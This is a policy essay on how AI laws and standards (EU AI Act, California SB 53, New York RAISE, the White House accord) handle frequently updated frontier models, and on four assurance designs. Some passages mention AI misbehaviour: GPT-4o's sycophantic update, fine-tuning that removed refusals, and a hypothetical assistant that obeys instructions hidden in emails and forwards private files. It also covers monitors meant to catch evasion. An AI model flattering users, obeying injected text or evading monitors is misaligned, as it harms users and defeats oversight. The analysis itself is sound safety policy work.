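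- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin
- there are no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that would be expected to increase the risk

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have reached the market before the code appeared. In the first case, the rule limits gradual drift, as comparison with the original device does under an FDA plan. The rule is weaker in the second case because an older model may never have been assessed as thoroughly.

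The benchmark condition sets a strict test for changes in capability but can miss regressions, because the total score may stay the same. The third condition covers changes in behaviour, but only those the company knows about. OpenAI did not know before release that its update was sycophantic, so a company in the same position could sincerely claim that its new model was similarly safe.

Firms that modify another firm's model face a separate test. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, such a firm generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a firm could use up to 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning without crossing the threshold, which is twice the amount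 at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

The test sensibly spares thousands of small firms from writing risk reports for minor adjustments, but it measures the compute used for a change, not its effect. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would use far less than a third of the original training compute. The original developer would have to update its report after making a similarly harmful change, but a downstream firm would not. The AI Act's separate rule on "substantial modification" applies to high-risk systems such as medical devices, so it fills only part of this gap.

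### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework and reviewing it every year.

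The law does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. This fits the law's general approach, which *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes in detail. Companies are trusted to design their own safety practices, and public bodies have ways to check them. Because developers set the trigger themselves, it can change as quickly as the technology. But two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it. If the law had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI could have argued that the update was too subtle to count.

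New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it to follow California's text closely. Both laws use the same 10^26 compute threshold, so if it becomes outdated, both will be affected. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California's deadlines depend on severity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

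### How the 10^26 threshold ages

When the law passed, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models could cross the threshold as computing technology and investment advanced. The legislature was also concerned about models below the threshold, mainly those from smaller companies or "behind the frontier", according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

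Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) also published the company's pretraining results over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The operation count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This matters because California's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run as well as the run itself.

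A fixed threshold loses coverage when training becomes more efficient. If a certain capability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Developers can also train larger models, so the threshold still covers the biggest ones. But it gradually stops covering models with the capabilities that seemed worrying when legislators chose the number.

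Kaplan's statement does not mean that Anthropic has escaped the law. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. The law's main duties, however, concern frontier models, so a covered company can release a model that is not covered. The following cases are invented:

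| Case | Is the company covered? | Is the model covered? | Transparency report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company A releases a more capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Company A trains that second model further, with another 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Company B releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 and has never trained a larger one | No | No | No |

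The second case is the troubling one, because no report is required for the better model. The duty to report critical safety incidents has the same limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Companies may still publish assessments voluntarily, as Anthropic does for models below the threshold, but the law does not guarantee what those assessments contain or that companies will keep publishing them.

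Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, as IT之家 also reports. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The change would bring the second case back under the law and match the EU's figure. But in the calculation above, a tenfold reduction would extend the threshold's useful life by only about 25 months, or about 15 if efficiency improved sixfold a year. Any fixed number needs regular revision, and each reduction also covers more models that pose little risk.

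The EU can revise its figure without a new law, since the Commission can amend the threshold and designate models below it based on their capabilities. An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists one for every year after that. Legislators must then pass any change, so the definition could lag behind the recommendation by many months.

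The department must also weigh practical criteria that favour compute. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, these include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate compute in advance but learns a model's capabilities only by testing it. However, compute is harder to verify than it seems, because companies usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed that the law covered several models that were below the threshold.

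In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, with baseline standards set by the state (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A missed trigger would then matter less, because assessment would no longer wait for the company to consider a release substantial. The state would still have to decide which models to include, and a requirement that applied only above 10^26 operations would leave out the same Claude models as the present law.

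## Ways to keep frontier AI standards current

When a trigger requires a company to reassess a model, the company needs an up-to-date standard to assess it against. Writing that standard can take so long that lawmakers postpone the duties that depend on it, as happened with the EU's AI Act.

### The standards that missed their deadline

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, in general terms. Harmonised standards supply the detail, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write these standards. They were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026, according to Euronews (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the date for several of them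 and reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case of further delays.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. According to Recital 40 of the official text on EUR-Lex, the duties were postponed because standards and guidance were late and member states were late in setting up national authorities.

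According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the standards took so long because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. One meeting in May 2025 involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries and over 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. None of these explanations for the late first edition involves models changing too quickly.

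In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. The committee would address any comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. Several key participants opposed the plan, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), and the law firm CMS reports that committee members warned the plan could undermine consensus. Publishing a standard with known objections to save time is reasonable if the second edition follows soon, but this committee's record gives little assurance that it will.

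The Omnibus also gives companies a reason to avoid updates. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the duties "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". A significant design change ends the exemption. A provider could therefore stay exempt by leaving a known fault in place, but might have to comply in full if it retrained the model to fix the fault.

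When a legal duty depends on an unfinished technical text, a delay in the text can delay the duty. This could also happen to the duties for frontier models, which are separate under the Act.

### Stable duties and changeable codes

One design puts duties that rarely need to change into law and leaves the detail to a code that experts revise often. The law might require developers to assess severe risks, while the code lists the current tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the closest precedent. If researchers discover a new danger, experts can add a test for it to the code without legislators having to amend the AI Act.

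The Omnibus keeps this route fairly simple by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal implementing act, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Companies can rely on a code once the EU has assessed it as adequate.

But the code's limited legal effect also makes it weak, because a company can decline to follow a stricter edition and argue that it meets the law in some other way. Frequent revision also isn't guaranteed. UL 4600, for example, had three editions in three years and then none for more than three years.

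### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The company must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, monitor them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An independent body can then certify the management system. UN Regulation 185 provides a precedent by requiring makers of driverless cars to have a management system focused more narrowly on safety, and the Dutch proposal would extend this approach to carmakers' AI work. CEN and CENELEC are also preparing a quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the AI Act.

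Like other process certificates, this one stays valid through any number of releases. It also covers facts that testing the finished model cannot reveal, such as whether anyone checked the training data or had the authority to stop a launch.

It is hard to show that a good process produces a safe model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out an argument with two premises: the system follows a framework, and no system that follows this framework poses an unacceptable risk. An audit can support the first premise, but the second needs evidence about models, which a management certificate does not contain. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after putting it through the usual review, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had completed each step might have found little wrong.

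Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer scheme, offered jointly by the American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC, that adds quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents to an audit of its controls. If a model changes every month, these tests would cover about one version in three.

### Limits agreed in advance

A developer and an outside assessor could also agree beforehand on which changes the developer may make and what results each new version must achieve. The FDA's change control plans are the precedent. For a frontier model, the agreement might permit more post-training as long as scores on tests of dangerous abilities stay below a set level and the model gains no new tools. The developer could release versions within these limits immediately, but would need an assessment before releasing any others.

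This lets assessors concentrate on the few releases that need assessment. As with a device plan, it also fixes the pass marks before the company finishes the model.

The two sides can set limits only for changes they foresee. The maker of a device that reads lung scans can list its likely changes because the device does only one task. A general-purpose model may acquire abilities its developer did not plan. For example, a limit on biological knowledge would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users.

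### A safety case for every release

Lee and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution pattern", a reusable outline for a safety case that the developer revises with every update. UL 4600 is the precedent for keeping such a case current, and the pattern uses the same kind of safety performance indicators. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update, with four kinds of support:

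| Part of the argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Change control | It followed a formal procedure for the update and can reverse it |
| Comparison | Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or an alternative system |
| Monitoring | Indicators from use stay within limits set beforehand |
| Governance | Records show who revalidated and approved the revised case |

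The benefit, as under UL 4600, is that engineers can find the claims an update affects instead of repeating every test.

The comparison is too lenient as worded. Suppose the old version helps with 10 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the new one with 18. This 80% rise is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.8. A developer could therefore pass by running a small test. Comparing each version only with the last one also lets small increases add up. A rise of 0.3 percentage points a month would usually go undetected in each monthly comparison, but it would take the rate from 1% to 4.6% in a year.

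A better rule would require the developer to show that the rate has not risen by more than an agreed margin, compared with a fixed reference version as well as the latest one. With a margin of one point, the new version above would fail. Lee and colleagues use a 5% margin in their worked case, a government system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score tenders. Reviews were inconsistent 3.0% of the time with two people and 2.8% with one person and the model. If the margin applies to the difference, as their formula suggests, the system would still pass with inconsistency as high as 8%. The case also does not test the pattern for continuous evolution, because it follows a different one.

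### A monthly update with a new tool

Suppose a company updates a general-purpose assistant every month. The June version has had more post-training and has a new tool for reading and sending email from the user's account. The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in incoming messages, so a stranger can make it forward private files. It has also become slightly more likely to help write fraudulent messages.

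| Design | Would probably catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in law, detail in a code | The new tool, if the code requires a fresh assessment for it | Hidden instructions, if the current edition has no test for them |
| Certified process | A release without the required review | Both faults, if staff followed a procedure that does not look for them |
| Limits agreed in advance | The new tool, because it is outside the limits | More help with fraud, if the rate stays within the limit or has none |
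| Updated safety case | Claims that the new tool makes false, and faults that the tests cover | An attack that nobody thought to test, or a small rise in fraud |

Limits agreed in advance would be the most reliable way to stop this release, because the company would only have to notice that the model had a new tool, without first understanding the danger. The safety case would then be most useful for finding the danger. An earlier version of the safety case might have relied on the claim that a person reads the model's output before anything happens, and that claim is false once the model can send email by itself.

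A yearly audit of the company might come after it had released another 11 versions. Auditors could still find that managers had overruled the limits, which the other designs would detect only if the company recorded it honestly.

The small increase in help with fraud is the hardest fault to catch. Catching it requires a large test, a strict margin and somebody who thought to test for fraud. In July, when the model gains no tool, the limits and the code may not require an outside assessment, so the developer's own comparison would be the main protection.

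The designs work better together than separately. The limits can hold a release, the safety case can show what to retest, the code can supply current tests, and auditors can check that the company waited. But combining them takes a lot of work, and a company releasing monthly could manage it only by automating most of the tests and records.

### The White House accord

Current American efforts mostly follow the second design. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.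 The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies agreed on dates in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the board committee |

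The auditors could therefore start a month before the company settles the standards it wants them to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. For a model that changes monthly, the commitments would be more useful if they linked an audit to particular releases, or at least required one within a set number of months.

Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules on auditors. Both arguments come from people who sell audits and would gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, but the gap is real, because two companies could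 hire auditors by the deadline and get reviews of very different quality.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This could help outside scrutiny keep up with releases better, because evaluators who are always there can examine each version while it is current. But Anthropic chooses whom to admit and can withdraw their access, unless a law or contract prevents it.

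### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 resembles the third design, with limits that rise over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

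Pachocki's main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If the piece that actually comes next had probability pᵢ, the loss over N pieces is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and the perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction.

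Perplexity has an advantage over the training threshold of 10^26 operations in American state laws, because it still shows the improvement when a company trains a better model with less computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this argument but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Anthropic's first objection is that the number leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

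| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic also argues that companies could shift their measured loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. It prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies' loss figures are not directly comparable currently because each company tests on its own code.

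Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a fixed limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since a limit would give companies more reason to improve models in other ways.

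These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their choice of metric suggests. Either way, perplexity would not help with the assistant in the example, because neither the email tool nor the post-training would change the loss of the underlying pretrained model.

### How far the comparison with cars and devices holds

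All four designs borrow from industries whose products have known uses. An emergency brake has to stop a car on certain roads and at certain speeds, and people can count the crashes. A general-purpose model may write a poem, advise on a medicine and search a company's network. Its developer cannot list every use and therefore cannot say with confidence which conditions the tests have missed.

Lee and colleagues add that traditional safety cases start from a specification and a systematic search for hazards, whereas developers discover many of a frontier model's abilities only after training it. They also say that many tasks have no agreed correct answer, so assessors have to compare the model with people or with another system that lacks formal certification.

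Some harms can still be counted. By the zero-failure formula, a company needs about 3 million fault-free conversations to show that a fault occurs in fewer than one in a million. A service with 500 million weekly users would have that many conversations in about an hour, even if each user had only one a week. Recognising the fault is harder, since a user who receives bad advice may never know.

The formula is much less useful for catastrophes. Ten years without one would show only that they happen less than about once every three years on average, and only if the models had stayed the same throughout. The formula also assumes that past conditions continue. Unlike pedestrians near a car with a detector, attackers study models for weaknesses, and once one finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it the next day.

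Aviation relies on analysis of the design instead of a long record of flights, so one reply is that safety engineers have dealt with uncountable harms before. The same kind of analysis gives weaker assurance for a large neural network, though, because engineers understand it far less well than they understand how a wing or a line of code works.

Lee and colleagues respond by changing the claims that a safety case makes. A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, that controls prevent it from using that ability, or that it is no more dangerous than an accepted alternative. The developer can make these arguments without a record of past catastrophes. But arguments from inability can expire quickly. Suppose a harmful software task would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the best models now complete 27-hour tasks half the time. At METR's doubling time of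 3.6 months, models would reach 100 hours in about seven months. The safety case would then have to rely on controls, so the developer would need to have them ready.

Zheng and colleagues propose assuring the system around the model instead of trying to prove the model safe. In their design for machines such as driverless cars and drones, a monitor watches the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the learned one behaves dangerously. Engineers keep numbered versions of the documents that define what each part must provide to the others, and revise them as the model and its training data change.

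This method transfers well to the email tool. Ordinary code could let the assistant send messages only to existing contacts and only after the user confirms, and retraining the model would not alter that code. Engineers could test the restriction once, then check whether each new model can get around it. The method is much less useful when the model does harm through its words alone. No verified controller can take over a conversation in which the model encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, and a filter for such advice is usually another trained model that also needs assessment.
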